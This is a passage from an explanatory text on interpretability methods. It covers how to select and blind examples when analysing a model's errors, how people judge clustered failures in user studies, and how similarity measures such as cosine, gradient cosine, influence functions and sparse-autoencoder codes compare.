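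The ten successes should resemble the failures as closely as possible. Suppose the hydrant is small in 12 of the 15 failures and 8 of the 10 successes. Size then doesn't look like a good explanation for the failures, because the proportion is the same in both groups. If the model also misses hydrants in 4 of the 10 aligned street scenes, the absence of a road can't be the only problem.

The five random examples are likely to reveal only common faults. They have an 83% chance of including a fault that affects 30% of the dataset, but only a 23% chance of including one that affects 5%. The analyst also cannot use a rate among the forty examples as an estimate for the whole dataset without correcting for how the examples were selected.

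This allocation depends on the model's results, so a colleague or a script has to draw the examples, shuffle them and hide which group each belongs to. An analyst who knows the plan can still do well by predicting failure on every conflicting instance and success on every aligned one. If the model gets all ten aligned instances right, this rule is correct for 25 of the 35 non-random examples, or 71%. The analyst has to beat that figure to show insight into individual cases.

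Writing down the selection rule before looking at any examples is also important. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studied explanations that describe how an input would have to change to get a different output. It found that cherry-picked explanations can be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, even when outsiders know a lot about how they were produced. The same could easily happen here if an analyst kept replacing dull examples with striking ones, since the final forty would show no sign of it.

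### Six experts and six instances

Jaunet and colleagues also hid the model's outputs when they tested VisQA with six deep-learning experts who hadn't helped to build it. After some training, each expert used the tool's attention maps to examine six instances and judge whether the model would be right, what it would answer and whether it would exploit a bias. The researchers chose a balanced mix of successes and failures, common and rare answers, and cases where they estimated that the model did or didn't exploit a bias. The experts were right about 75% of the time on success or failure, 61% on the exact answer and 75% on whether the model exploited a bias.

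Six experts judging six instances give at most 36 judgements per question, so these percentages correspond to about 27, 22 and 27 correct judgements. If the judgements were independent, someone guessing between two options would get 27 or more right only about 0.2% of the time. But all six experts saw the same instances, so one easy instance could produce six correct judgements. In the extreme case where the experts always agreed, the study would contain only six independent results, and someone guessing would get at least four right about a third of the time.

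The study also had no comparison group working without the attention maps, so it's unclear how much the maps helped. An expert might have predicted many of the results from the picture and the question alone.

The result for bias is harder to interpret because nobody knows whether the model used a bias on these instances. The researchers scored the experts against a reference based on how rare the correct answer was, so the 75% is best understood as agreement with a frequency rule. An expert could score well by recognising rare answers, without understanding how the model worked. VisQA normally displays answer frequencies, which would make this easier if the experts could see them.

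### Coverage, prototypes and error groups

An analyst who doesn't yet suspect a shortcut needs another way to choose examples. One option is SP-LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It starts with explanations that give each feature of an input, such as a word, a weight for its contribution to the model's output. The importance of feature j across all instances is:

importance(j) = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

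Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight of feature j in the explanation of instance i. SP-LIME repeatedly picks the instance whose explanation adds the most feature importance not covered by earlier picks. Suppose "terrible", "acting" and "plot" have importances of 5, 4 and 2. If the first film review's explanation contains "terrible" and "acting", it adds 9. A second with "terrible" and "plot" adds only 2. This avoids repeating features, but a single example of a feature can't show whether the model treats it consistently. The selection also depends on the explanations being accurate.

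MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo introduced in the same year, selects prototypes and criticisms. The prototypes are a small set of instances whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the whole dataset. The criticisms are instances that the prototypes represent badly. The method finds them mainly by looking for a large value of:

| average similarity to the data − average similarity to the prototypes |

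If the prototypes are all yellow bananas in kitchens, but the data also include many green bananas on trees, the tree pictures will score highly as criticisms. When the similarities come from the inputs alone, neither the prototypes nor the criticisms take account of the model's errors, so a criticism may be an unusual picture that the model handles easily.

Slice discovery algorithms look for groups of similar instances, called slices, on which the model does badly. *Visual Auditor* (Munechika, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses one called SliceFinder for data with recorded features, such as age and occupation. SliceFinder takes into account both how much worse the model does on a slice than overall and how large the slice is, so that a few outliers don't count as a pattern. Visual Auditor also displays slices on which the model does unusually well, for comparison.

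Photographs often have no recorded features of this kind. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, convert each image into a list of numbers, then group the images using these numbers and the model's errors. *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) instead groups images by the visual features in the regions that most influenced the model. If the model is accurate on a group but relies on the wrong region, it may be using a shortcut. If it is often wrong despite relying on the right region, the images may be mislabeled. This approach can find shortcuts that lead to correct answers, which an analyst who looks only at errors will miss.

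### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A group of similar errors is useful only if people draw correct conclusions from it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 computer science students who had some background in machine learning or computer vision. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs from COCO. Some sets came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of images in which the model had missed an object. For each set, the student described a type of image they thought the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza.

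The researchers then checked each hypothesis on new images that matched the description. They counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 points lower than on images of that object in general.

| Source of the photographs | Average number matching the student's description | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 of 20 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 of 20 | 49% |
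| Domino | 12.9 of 20 | 73% |

The students' descriptions matched significantly more photographs in the PlaneSpot and Domino sets than in the random ones. The share of correct hypotheses differed significantly only between Domino and random errors. The percentages cover 136 of the 180 hypotheses, because the researchers couldn't find at least 15 matching images for the others. The study therefore provides little evidence about rare types of image.

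Hypotheses that matched most of the photographs were no more likely to be correct than hypotheses overall. For the Domino and PlaneSpot sets, 60% of the hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms may select an unrepresentative sample of errors from a group.

Suppose a model finds 90% of stop signs in any weather, and 200 of the photographs show stop signs in snow. An algorithm could collect the 20 snowy failures and leave out the 180 snowy successes. The failures would all fit the description "stop signs in snow", but the model does no worse in snow. Johnson and colleagues propose that tools retrieve examples that contradict the user's hypothesis. The ten conflicting successes in the plan for forty examples serve a similar purpose.

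Three students saw each set, and they often disagreed. For the Domino and PlaneSpot sets, they all gave the same hypothesis only 25% of the time and gave three different ones 30% of the time. It therefore helps to have a second reader, especially if both readers write down their explanations before comparing them.

In *ESCAPE*, Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could find shortcuts that the researchers had deliberately introduced by skewing the training data. Twenty-two participants with experience in machine learning or statistics looked for the causes of errors in a cat-and-dog classifier. Half used the ESCAPE tool, which groups similar images and shows contrasting cases side by side. The other half had a table of the model's errors and a plain list of images with the true class, predicted class and model's confidence.

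Eight of the 11 ESCAPE users found the association between cages and cats, compared with 2 of the 11 others. For grass and dogs, the counts were 7 and 1. The difference was smaller for people and dogs, at 6 and 4. Hardly anyone in either group found the two weakest associations, which involved coloured objects and blue denim. Ahn and colleagues report a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.39, so people were usually right about the associations they named but missed most of those present.

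These results may overstate how well people spot unexpected shortcuts. Participants often reasoned from common sense, for example that dogs spend more time outdoors and so may be associated with grass. This worked because the planted association matched what people already believed. Common sense would help less with a shortcut such as a camera's watermark.

How much people like a tool is also a poor guide to whether their conclusions are correct. The four experts who tried Visual Auditor gave it an average of 6.75 out of 7 for helping them understand model bias, but the study didn't check whether their beliefs about the model were correct. In Johnson and colleagues' study, students found the PlaneSpot and Domino sets similarly easy to describe, although 49% of their hypotheses were correct for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino.

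### The order of the examples

The order in which people see a model's successes and failures may affect what they believe about it. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw successes first relied on the model too much, while people who saw errors first underestimated it. An earlier study looked for order effects between sessions and found none.

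Pesenti and colleagues ran two larger experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly marked where a model had found a face. They had six seconds to accept the box or move it. In the first experiment, the boxes were correct 60% of the time overall, but some participants saw most of the errors in the first half and others in the second.

The order in which people saw the model's errors had little effect on how accurately they placed the boxes. On difficult images where the model's box was wrong, people who had seen most of the errors early agreed slightly less with the model. Their boxes overlapped the model's by 19% on average, compared with 24% for people who saw most of the errors late. In the second experiment, participants believed that the model had been updated between two sessions, and its accuracy in the first session had no significant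 effect on how much they agreed with it in the second.

These results are reassuring, but moving a box is much simpler than explaining a model's behaviour. An analyst who reads fifteen failures in a row may settle on an explanation that later examples don't change, and these experiments didn't test for this. Shuffling the forty examples takes almost no effort, and two analysts can read the same set in different orders.

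Analysts should read the examples before any AI-written summary of them. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews had more influence on people's attitudes and intentions to buy when they came before the reviews than when they came after. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. The participants were judging products, so the effect on people analysing models could be larger or smaller.

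### Keeping track of what remains unread

Even with a careful plan, an analyst may spend most of their time on examples that seem interesting and neglect the rest. *A Unified Comparison of User Modeling Techniques for Predicting Data Interaction* (Ha, Monadjemi and colleagues, 2022) calls this exploration bias and compares it to the bias that arises when a researcher doesn't sample randomly. Methods for detecting it essentially compare the distribution of the items a person has examined with that of the whole dataset.

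Narechania, Coscia and colleagues (2021) built *Lumos*, an interface that makes this comparison while the user works. Points on a chart turn a darker blue the more often the user examines them. A separate panel shows each feature's distribution in the data, such as the age ratings of films, and overlays the distribution among the examined items. A feature's panel turns red if the two distributions differ a lot and green if they are similar.

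A simple version of this needs only a spreadsheet. Suppose 50% of the questions in a dataset are about colour, 30% about counting and 20% about position. If the analyst has read 30 colour questions, 8 counting questions and 2 position questions, their shares of the sample are 75%, 20% and 5%. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares is 25 percentage points, so the analyst could match the dataset's shares exactly by replacing 10 of the 40 examples.

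Lumos lets users choose a target that is proportional to the data, equal across categories or entirely their own, since matching the data exactly isn't always the aim. An analyst following the plan for forty examples would set a target of 25 conflicting, 10 aligned and 5 random instances, and could ask for a proportional mix of question types within each group. The display would then flag departures from the plan but not the deliberate emphasis on conflicting instances.

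In a study with 24 participants, Narechania and colleagues found that Lumos made people more aware of how they were exploring the data, but greater awareness doesn't necessarily lead to more accurate conclusions. Lumos counts a point as examined after someone hovers over it for 350 milliseconds, which is far too short to read an example. An analyst's log should count only examples with a completed record.

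Such displays can reveal neglect only in recorded features. If the dataset has no field for lighting, an analyst could read forty daytime photographs without any warning that none were taken at night. The five random examples offer some protection. If a third of the photographs were taken at night, there is an 87% chance that the five include at least one of them.

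## Measuring how similar two examples are

After reading one example closely, an analyst usually wants to see others like it. Jaunet and colleagues report that the experts who tried VisQA wanted to switch quickly between similar instances, to check whether a behaviour appeared across different cases. The experts suggested three kinds of similar instance: one with the exact same question, one with a similar image, and one on which a chosen attention head (the part of the model that produces a single attention map) distributes its attention similarly.

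Each of these holds something different fixed, so each tests a different claim. For example, the model wrongly answered "yes" to the question "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?". Asking the same question about other pictures tests whether the answer depends on the picture. If the model answers "yes" wherever the knife is, the wording alone may be producing the answer. Using similar pictures, such as other photographs of knives among fruit, tests whether this kind of scene is the difficulty, because the object detector may miss such knives whatever the question. And since one head had linked the word "knife" mostly to fruit, the analyst could look for other instances where that head links a word to the wrong objects and check whether the model tends to answer those wrongly too.

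To find such instances, the analyst needs a similarity measure, a function that scores how alike two instances are. The instances most similar to the one under study, according to this measure, are its neighbours.

### Matching the text

Exact matching works well for GQA, because its questions come from templates and the same wording recurs with many pictures. People rarely write the same question twice, so for other datasets the analyst might measure how many words two questions share. If A and B are the sets of words in the two questions, the Jaccard similarity is:

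J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"Is the train blue?" and "Is the train red?" share three of their five distinct words, so their word-overlap score is 0.6. "Is the train late?" also scores 0.6 with each of them, although it isn't about colour, while "What colour is the train?" scores only 0.5 with "Is the train blue?".

TF-IDF weighting reduces the effect of common words. It multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a text by log(N / n), where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. In a set of 1,000 questions, a word found in 900 of them gets a factor of 0.11, and a word found in 10 gets 4.6. Sharing the word "train" then counts for much more than sharing "the".

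These measures miss synonyms and ignore word order, so "Is the cat on the dog?" and "Is the dog on the cat?" look identical. They also don't involve the model, so they take little compute but can't show whether the model treats two questions alike.

### Distance, cosine and dot product

Most other measures compare vectors, which are lists of numbers. An embedding is a vector that a model produces to represent an input. For two vectors a and b, the three standard measures are:

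distance(a, b) = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

dot(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ

cos(a, b) = dot(a, b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The measures can choose different neighbours. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and there are two candidates:

| Measure | Score for (3, 3) | Score for (0.9, 0.1) | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 3.0 | 0.9 | (3, 3) |
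| Cosine | 0.71 | 0.99 | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Distance (lower is closer) | 3.61 | 0.14 | (0.9, 0.1) |

The dot product is largest for (3, 3) because that vector is long, even though it points in a different direction from the query. Cosine does not depend on length. If the analyst scales every vector to length 1, all three measures give the same ranking.

The choice of vector matters as much as the formula. Vectors from a separate embedding model show how similarly that model represents two inputs. To measure how similarly the model under study represents them, the analyst needs its hidden states, the vectors it computes between input and output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) uses two summaries of a language model's final layer: the hidden state at the last token (a token is a word or part of a word) and the average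 over all the tokens. A language model predicts the next token from the last token's state, so the first summary probably depends more on the answer the model is about to give.

Standard distances can mislead when examples are represented by recorded features. Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, gives the example of academic journals described by five numbers, including their yearly citations and number of articles. Plain Euclidean distance doesn't account for which features matter more, or whether one feature matters only when another has a certain value.

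Hüllermeier also asks how similar two cases have to be before one can explain the other. A cosine similarity of 0.8 means little by itself, because in some embeddings nearly every pair scores that high. As a baseline, the analyst can score 1,000 random pairs and check where the neighbour's score falls among them.

Hüllermeier's own suggestion is to compare differences. If journals a and b differ in the same way as journals c and d, and a is rated higher than b, we might expect c to be rated higher than d. For a feature scaled from 0 to 1, the strength of the analogy is:

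v(a, b, c, d) = 1 − |(a − b) − (c − d)|

The value is zero if the two differences have opposite signs. This measure suits an analyst who has made minimal edits and wants to know whether two edits changed their instances by a similar amount.

### Comparing attention patterns

An attention map has one row for each word or object, and the weights in a row add up to 1. The analyst can therefore treat two rows, P and Q, as probability distributions and compare them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

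JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

It is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows with no overlap.

This works only if the columns mean the same thing in both maps. Suppose the word "knife" gives 90% of its attention to the knife and 10% to an apple in each of two pictures. If the detector lists the knife first in one picture and second in the other, the rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their divergence is 0.53, although the head did the same thing both times. If the pictures have different numbers of objects, the formula doesn't apply.

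VisQA can subtract one map from another. Jaunet and colleagues use this to compare "Is the train blue?" with "Is the train red?" on the same picture, and found that one head linked the colour word to a train only when the colour matched. They warn that the questions must differ by only a few words, because otherwise the rows and columns of the two maps don't line up.

For inputs of different lengths, the analyst can compare summaries of the maps. VisQA already computes one called the k-number, the share of a row's items needed to reach 90% of its attention. With 20 objects, a row with 92% of its attention on one object has a k-number of 5%, and an even row has 90%. Schoenegger and Roth keep more detail by taking the 128 largest singular values from each layer's map. Singular values describe the overall structure of a table of numbers and stay the same when its rows or columns change order.

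Neither summary shows what the head attended to. A head that links "knife" firmly to the knife gets the same k-number as one that links it just as firmly to an apple. For the knife failure, a better measure would be the share of attention from the key noun to the object it names. This share means the same thing in every picture, but someone has to identify the object.

An attention head may not serve the same function as the head in the same position in another model. When Jaunet and colleagues compared models, they searched all the heads in a layer for the one that matched.

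### Comparing attributions

Attributions are the feature weights that explanation methods produce, like those SP-LIME uses to choose varied examples. The analyst can also use them to find similar ones:

similarity(x, x′) = cos(a(x), a(x′))

Here a(x) lists the attributions for input x, with zero for any feature x doesn't contain. Suppose the features are the words "terrible", "slow" and "music", and two film reviews have attributions of (0.6, 0.2, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.1). Their similarity is 0.93 because the model relied mainly on "terrible" in both, though the reviews might otherwise have little in common.

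This makes attributions useful for testing a claim about a cue, but the result depends on the explanation method. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same model's output on the same input. Attributions for images are also harder to compare because a pixel in one picture has no counterpart in another, so the analyst has to compare named objects or regions.

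### Gradients and influence functions

Training changes a model's parameters to reduce its loss, which for a classifier is usually −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The gradient of the loss, g(z), records how the loss on instance z would respond to a small change in each parameter. Two instances with similar gradients would therefore change the model in similar ways if it trained on them. Three common measures use gradients:

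gradient dot product = dot(g(z), g(z′))

gradient cosine = cos(g(z), g(z′))

influence = dot(g(z), H⁻¹g(z′))

The dot product of two examples' loss gradients estimates how much a small training step on one example would reduce the loss on the other. The cosine similarity of the gradients removes the effect of their lengths.

The influence function, which Koh and Liang applied to machine-learning models in 2017, estimates how much the loss on z would rise if the model had trained without z′. The calculation uses the Hessian, H, a table that records the curvature of the training loss for every pair of parameters, so a model with 2.2 million parameters has a Hessian with nearly 5 trillion entries. Researchers approximate the calculation, but it still takes a lot of computation.

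A training example can be very similar to a test example yet have little influence on the model's prediction. If a training set contains ten copies of a photograph, removing one of them may hardly change the model, so each copy has little influence on a prediction about that same photograph. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes similarity from influence. It ranks training data by how close the model's representations of the data are to its representation of the output, and doesn't claim that the top-ranked data caused the output.

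### Three tests of fourteen measures

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed comparison of these measures in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*. They studied explanations that justify a prediction by showing the most similar training example, and devised three minimum requirements for choosing that example.

The model randomisation test checks whether a similarity measure depends on the model. The researchers ranked the training instances by similarity to a test instance, first with a trained model and then with one that had random parameters. A high correlation between the two rankings suggests that the measure depends little on what the model has learned.

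In the identical class test, the nearest training instance must belong to the class the model predicted. Hanawa and colleagues argue that people would lose trust in a model that labeled a picture as a cat because the picture resembled one of a dog.

The identical subclass test is harder. The researchers randomly merged each dataset's classes into two groups and trained a model to tell the groups apart. To pass the test, the nearest instance had to come from the same original class as the test instance. For example, if cats and frogs were in the same group, the nearest instance to a cat had to be another cat. The test used only instances the model had classified correctly.

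The six datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10), questions (TREC), news headlines (AGNews) and two tables of measurements (Vehicle and Segment). The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on each dataset. They also trained a total of seven neural networks, the largest of which, MobileNetV2, had 2.2 million parameters. They repeated each test 10 times with 500 test instances. The scores are the average share of instances that passed.

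| Measure | Randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, raw input | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Distance, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Cosine, raw input | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, raw input | Failed | 0.336 | 0.346 |
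| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Dot product, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.630 | 0.488 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence function | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel | Passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The relative influence function is a cosine version of the influence function, and the Fisher kernel replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix. Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine because it was the only measure that did well on all three tests.

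The measures based on dot products did badly because they gave high scores to training examples with very long vectors. A few unusual training images kept coming up as the nearest neighbour, whatever the test image showed. For the headline "some people not eligible to get in on google ipo", the influence function ranked a sports headline, "matching wits on politics", first. Gradient cosine ranked one about Google News in China first, and cosine on the raw words ranked "insiders get rich through google ipo" first, which most readers would probably consider the closest of the three.

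Using cosine instead of the dot product largely fixes the problem. It raised the influence function's class score from 0.372 to 0.779. The Fisher kernel's individual scores imply an even larger rise, from 0.226 to about 0.96.

Gradient cosine's lead on the subclass test is less secure than it looks in the table. Its average covers all 13 models, but the average for cosine over all hidden layers covers only the seven neural networks, because logistic regression has no hidden layers. On those seven, hidden-layer cosine averaged about 0.74 and gradient cosine about 0.72. On MobileNetV2, hidden-layer cosine scored 0.71 and gradient cosine 0.54.

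The hidden-layer cosine failed the randomisation test because its rankings for trained and random models correlated at 0.78 on MNIST and 0.77 on Segment. The correlation was 0.26 or lower on the other five networks, including 0.02 on MobileNetV2. Cosine on the last layer alone passed, despite a correlation of 0.60 on Segment. An analyst who wants to use hidden states would do better to repeat the test on their own model than to rely on the pass or fail in the table.

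A measure that finds a good nearest neighbour may also still return a poor list of neighbours. Hanawa and colleagues ran a stricter version of the subclass test, in which all ten nearest instances had to share the test instance's subclass. On MobileNetV2, gradient cosine passed for 6% of test instances and hidden-layer cosine for 16%.

### A gradient that contains the label

Gradient cosine's class score of 0.996 looks less impressive given that the gradient is computed from the loss, which depends on the label. The other four gradient-based measures also depend on the label, but the remaining nine use only the input or the model's internal response to it.

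Hanawa and colleagues work this out for logistic regression. The residual r is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The gradient for each class is that class's residual multiplied by the input x, so:

gradient cosine = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

When two instances have the same label, cos(r, r′) can't be negative. When the labels differ, it often is.

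Suppose the model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.8 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.1 for frog. It predicts "cat", so the residual is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). Now suppose the training set contains the identical photograph with the label "dog". Its residual is (0.8, −0.9, 0.1), and the gradient cosine between the two examples is −0.81. Pixel values aren't negative, so no photograph labelled "cat" can score below zero, and the measure ranks the identical photograph below all of those in the training set.

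With two classes, cos(r, r′) is exactly 1 when the labels match and −1 when they differ, so gradient cosine passes the class test almost by construction for a two-class logistic regression on non-negative inputs. In larger networks, the gradient also depends on the hidden layers, but Hanawa and colleagues found that the residuals were essential there too.

They present this as the reason gradient cosine succeeds, not as a flaw in the test. They also rightly point out that the residuals alone scored around chance on the subclass test, so the rest of the gradient must contribute something. But the label still helps on that test by ruling out instances from the other merged class. On AGNews, gradient cosine for the logistic regression scored 0.72, and plain cosine on the inputs scored 0.53. In this simple model, the two measures differ mainly in the effect of the label. A fairer comparison would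 restrict every measure to training instances with the predicted label.

An analyst using gradients also has to choose which label to give the instance under study. Suppose a model calls a green banana "yellow". A gradient computed with "yellow" will tend to find instances that push the model toward that answer, while one computed with "green" will tend to find instances that would correct the mistake. Hanawa and colleagues used the model's prediction as the label. To find mislabelled duplicates, the analyst should use a measure that doesn't include the label.

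### Gradients in large language models

A full gradient has one number per parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters, it takes up about 28 gigabytes per example at four bytes per number. Researchers now compress gradients with random projections, which roughly preserve dot products. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) reduced each gradient to 16,384 numbers, or about 64 kilobytes.

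They then tested what gradient cosine measures in language models. They took questions from five benchmarks, including general knowledge, school mathematics and predicting what computer code does, and wrote each set in seven answer formats, such as yes/no, options A to D, and a structured data format called JSON. This gave 35 datasets in which the task and the format varied independently. For two datasets A and B, they averaged the gradient cosine over pairs of examples and corrected for noise:

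corrected alignment = c(A, B) / √(c(A, A) × c(B, B))

Here c(A, B) is the average cosine between examples from dataset A and examples from dataset B, and c(A, A) is the average cosine between different examples within A.

Alignment was about 0.4 between datasets with different tasks but the same type of answer format, and about zero between versions of the same questions in different format types. This pattern held for models from four families with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early training onwards. As a baseline, 280 pairs of datasets that shared neither task nor format type had an average alignment of −0.001.

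The correction makes the effect look larger than it would be for two individual examples. If the average cosine within each dataset were 0.1, for instance, an average of 0.04 between datasets would give a corrected value of 0.4. The study also covers only question answering in English. Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone using gradient cosine to find questions that need the same ability. The neighbours of a wrong multiple-choice answer in mathematics may simply be other multiple-choice questions. Searching within one format avoids this problem.

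Kim and colleagues found the same tendency in LESS, a 2024 method that selects training data by gradient cosine. When the target was MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, LESS selected examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool. They acknowledge that data in the right format often improves benchmark scores, so this tendency doesn't make LESS a bad way to choose training data.

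Hidden states take less computation than gradients and can work better. *DATE-LM* (2025) tested how well several measures find harmful examples in training data. With Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, hidden-state similarity scored 0.989 on the easier version of the test and gradient cosine scored 0.567. On the harder version, the scores were 0.585 and 0.442. Gradients did better in some cases. With the much smaller Pythia-1b, the gradient-based method LESS scored 0.704 on the easier version, slightly above hidden states at 0.672.

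Different kinds of measure also produce different neighbours. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 measures based on gradients, internal states, separate embedding models and word overlap, using seven language models and five tasks. Measures of the same kind agreed moderately well on how to rank the training data. Agreement between different kinds was low and varied with the task, but was stable across models. Before relying on a list of twenty neighbours, an analyst can check how many also appear on a list from another kind of measure. If few do, "similar" needs a more precise definition, though neither list is necessarily wrong.

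### Similarity that can be broken down by feature

Even if a measure finds good neighbours, a single score doesn't explain why it chose them. Hüllermeier argues that people are unlikely to accept a similar case as an explanation if they can't see what makes it similar. Sparse autoencoders offer one solution. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form:

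c = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂c + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|cⱼ|

The vector x might be a hidden state or an embedding. The code c holds the feature values, σ is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The last term in the loss pushes most feature values towards zero. *Xetrieval* (2026) instead keeps only a fixed number of features active, then has a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it most.

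The analyst can compare two codes with cosine and split the score into the contribution of each feature:

contribution of feature j = cⱼc′ⱼ / (‖c‖ × ‖c′‖)

Suppose the picture from the knife question has feature values of 2 for fruit, 1 for kitchen and 2 for knife. A possible neighbour has 2 for fruit, 2 for kitchen and 1 for plate. Their cosine similarity is 0.67, of which fruit contributes 0.44 and kitchen 0.22. Knife contributes nothing, so the analyst can see that this neighbour is no use for testing how the model handles knives.

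*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) uses this approach to search medical documents. It ranks the documents by the cosine similarity of their sparse codes and shows which features put a document first. Because a plausible feature description can be wrong, it also tests whether each description can be used to predict which texts will activate the feature.

Both search systems apply the autoencoder to the output of an embedding model, so the features describe how that embedding model represents a text. To learn about a different model, the analyst needs an autoencoder trained on that model's hidden states. Training it takes most of the computation, since searching the codes afterwards takes fairly little. According to *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026), standard database software can already search sparse vectors, and other researchers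 have matched the accuracy of dense vectors with a fraction of the storage.

### Agreement with human judgement

If the analyst wants neighbours that people would consider similar, they can test the measure against people's judgements. *Aligned Machine* (2026) describes a simple way to collect them. Each of 115 participants repeatedly compared two pairs of items and chose the pair whose members were closer in meaning. With 25 choices each, this produced up to 2,875 judgements for testing embedding models. People may find such comparisons easier than rating similarity on a scale. The analyst can then score a measure by how often it gives the pair people chose the higher similarity score.

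The choice of embedding model can make a large difference. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) reports 83.6% agreement with human judgements for Ada, an OpenAI text embedding model, but 66.1% for SBERT and 64.8% for CLIP. All three models date from 2022 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) compared embeddings of survey questions about personal values with human data averaged over 49 countries. Across 171 pairs of values, the two sets of similarities correlated at 0.74, so the embeddings accounted for about 55% of the variation. The human figures appear to reflect how people's answers to the questions correlated, which isn't quite the same as how similar people think the questions are.

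Analysts can run a small version of such a test on their own data. With 50 comparisons and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 11 points, which is precise enough to reject a poor measure but not to choose between two good ones.

A measure of how a model represents its inputs should not be judged by whether it agrees with people. Dembinsky and colleagues note that an explanation can seem plausible to people without being faithful to the model. If a model has similar hidden states for pictures of a hydrant and a parked car, a person might call that a mistake, but the model could be responding to the road in both pictures.

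### Choosing a measure

The analyst should decide what has to stay the same between the two instances before choosing a formula.

| Measure | Question it suits | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Does the answer change when only the picture does? | Almost none | Finds nothing when people write the questions freely |
| Word overlap | Does the model do the same with similar wording? | Almost none | Misses synonyms and word order |
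| Cosine on a separate model's embeddings | What happens on inputs with similar content? | One run of the embedding model per instance | Reflects the embedding model's view of the input |
| Cosine on hidden states | Which inputs does this model represent alike? | One run of the model per instance | Results change with the layer and token chosen |
| Dot product | Does the length of the vector matter as well as its direction? | Same as cosine | Returns the same few long vectors for every query |
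| Attention divergence | Does this head do the same thing on a slightly changed input? | One run, plus storage for the maps | Rows and columns don't line up |
| k-number or singular values | Is this head equally focused on inputs of different lengths? | One run and a short calculation | Ignores what the head attends to |
| Cosine on attributions | Does the model rely on the same features? | Often many runs per instance | Inherits errors from the explanation method |
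| Gradient cosine | Which instances would change the model in the same way? | A run and a gradient calculation per instance, with compression for large models | Groups instances by label or answer format |
| Influence function | Which training instances affected this prediction? | Very high | Favours unusual instances with large gradients |
| Cosine on sparse codes | Which features do two instances share? | Training an autoencoder, then cheap searches | Feature descriptions can be wrong or incomplete |

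## Testing whether a behaviour holds across similar cases

An analyst who can find an instance's neighbours can check whether the behaviour they saw in it is typical. Jaunet and colleagues say that a single instance can suggest a hypothesis to test on more data, but cannot confirm or refute it. The test is mostly counting, and mistakes tend to come from how the analyst chose the cases or from reading too much into small numbers.

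### Deciding what to count

The analyst begins by writing down the behaviour and the cases it should apply to. "The model struggles with 'and'" is too vague. A better version is "When a question asks whether a picture contains both X and Y, and it contains only Y, the model answers 'yes'." This shows which cases are relevant and which answers would count against the hypothesis. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets similar requirements for any claim about a model's internal workings. A targeted test should be able to disprove the claim, and the finding should be reproducible and predict what happens on new inputs.

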